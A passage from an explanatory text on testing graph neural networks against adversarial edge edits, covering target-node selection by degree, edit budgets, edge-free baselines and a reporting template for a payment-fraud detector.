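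Real defences have benefited from a milder form of this. Some earlier work on adversarial training also used self-training, in which one model uses the clean graph to predict labels for all unlabelled nodes, including the test nodes, and a second model trains on those predictions. Gosch and colleagues tested the effects of the two methods separately on Cora and found that self-training produced most of the gain in robustness, and that adversarial training alone could even reduce robustness.

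One warning sign is that the model trains on the whole of Cora before the attacker edits it. Another is that accuracy barely changes at budgets large enough to rewrite most of the graph, though this can also mean that the model ignores edges. Attacks made before training do not raise the same problem, because the model never sees the clean graph. In the payment example, the tester should split the data by date, as Heijmans and colleagues did, training on earlier months and testing on later ones.

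### Which nodes the test attacks

The choice of target nodes can change the result as much as the choice of attack. Ngo and colleagues examined this in their May 2026 benchmark, which took 453,461 training runs. Of these, 354,501 went into choosing the settings of the models, and the remaining 98,960 measured seven attacks on six graphs, against both ordinary and defended networks. For most graphs they used five random splits of the data and trained three times on each. Each run attacked 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly:

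- the 10 with the highest degree
- the 10 with the lowest degree
- the 10 with the largest margin between the correct class and the runner-up
- the 10 with the smallest margin
- 10 chosen at random.

The usual practice, which began with Nettack, is to take 10 nodes with large margins, 10 with small margins and 20 at random, with no attention to degree. Ngo and colleagues found that degree matters a great deal. The table shows how often the three leading attacks made ordinary networks misclassify a node:

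| Node's degree | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 2 | 84% | 83% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

In a separate comparison of attacks made before training, the highest-degree targets were misclassified only 5% to 28% of the time, even without a defence. The researchers conclude that tests that ignore degree overstate how fragile graph networks are.

Part of this effect comes from the way they set the budget. A single edit can replace the only link of a node with one neighbour, but only a fifteenth of the links of a node with 15. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead made the budget proportional to degree and attacked 20 nodes in each of six degree groups. They found that the number of edits needed usually grows in proportion to degree. The two results are compatible because high-degree nodes take more edits to fool, but this makes them safer only if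 the attacker is limited by the number of edits.

With one edit on Cora, PRBCD caused 32.1% of targets to be misclassified, compared with 26.3% to 29.6% for five other optimised attacks on the same network. A simple baseline reached 13.2%. It chooses at random between adding and deleting an edge, favours well-connected nodes when it adds, and uses a rough measure of influence when it deletes. PRBCD had an advantage because it had prepared its edits on a network of the same type, and it did not keep its lead on other types.

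These percentages are not estimates for the whole of Cora, because 40 of the 50 targets are extreme cases. To estimate a figure for the whole graph, a tester should sample nodes at random and report extreme groups separately. Reporting a single average without explaining how the targets were chosen suggests that the tester did not consider whether they represent the graph.

The baseline did much better against defended networks, where it caused the most errors in 19 of 45 comparisons of test-time attacks on three citation graphs. Ngo and colleagues therefore doubt how much the sophisticated attacks have improved. A more likely explanation, at least in part, is that the edits for those attacks were prepared on undefended networks. The benchmark is transductive, and it deliberately leaves out attacks designed around each defence, on the grounds that a practical attacker would not know which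 one is in use. Its low error rates for defended models are therefore weak evidence about a well-informed attacker.

In the benchmark, choosing the attacked model's settings on validation data, as a company would, also changed misclassification rates by about five points on average compared with fixed settings, and by up to 19 points. Attacking a model with default settings may therefore test a model that nobody would deploy.

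### A range of budgets and a model without edges

As with a norm radius, the tester should report results over several edit budgets, starting at zero and stopping at a sensible limit. Mujkanovic and colleagues stop where accuracy falls to that of a network that ignores edges, because beyond that point the best response to an attack is to discard the graph. If the edge-free network scores 60% and the graph network falls from 84% to 60% as the budget rises to 6%, results at a 10% budget have little practical meaning.

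Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim use the same comparison for fraud detection. They call it a "trust trap" when using the graph helps a detector on clean data but no longer helps under attack. In 58 of 90 settings across six graphs, detectors trained on clean data did worse under attack than their counterparts that don't use edges. The most useful single result for the payment company might be the dollar amount at which this happens. The comparison model should use only information that the attacker's payments cannot change, so it would have to leave out the average payment as well as the links.

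An edge-free model also helps identify defences that are robust only because they discard the graph's edges. On Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages that tend to link to pages of other classes, Ngo and colleagues could not make GNNGuard misclassify any target at any budget, because it had removed every edge. The benchmark attacks only nodes that the model already classifies correctly, so the perfect score doesn't show how many others it gets wrong. Reporting GNNGuard's clean accuracy beside that of an edge-free network would have shown how much accuracy the defence lost.

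### A reporting template

The entries below are for the payment example. A test on images would replace the money and payment limits with a norm, a radius and the pixel scale.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Goal and knowledge | Fraudulent accounts pass as honest; the attacker knows the detector in full |
| Permitted changes | New payments from three accounts; no erased, altered or backdated records |
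| Limits | $200 in fees and lost money, 50 payments per account, $1 to $1,000 each within the balance |
| True label | Whether the holder knowingly took part in fraud; how many cases investigators reviewed and how many labels changed |
| Training and test data | The months used for each, and how the detector's settings were chosen |
| Targets | Number of three-account groups, how they were sampled, and results by number of past payments |
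| Attack | Search methods, steps and restarts, the model that supplied the gradients, and any changes made to get past the defence |
| Main result | Share of fraudulent accounts still caught at $0, $25, $50, $100 and $200, with the spread over repeated runs |
| Comparisons | The same figures under random payments, and for a detector that ignores payments |
| Side effects | Honest accounts flagged before and after the attack |
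| Proof, if any | Share of accounts certified, and the exact set of payments the proof covers |
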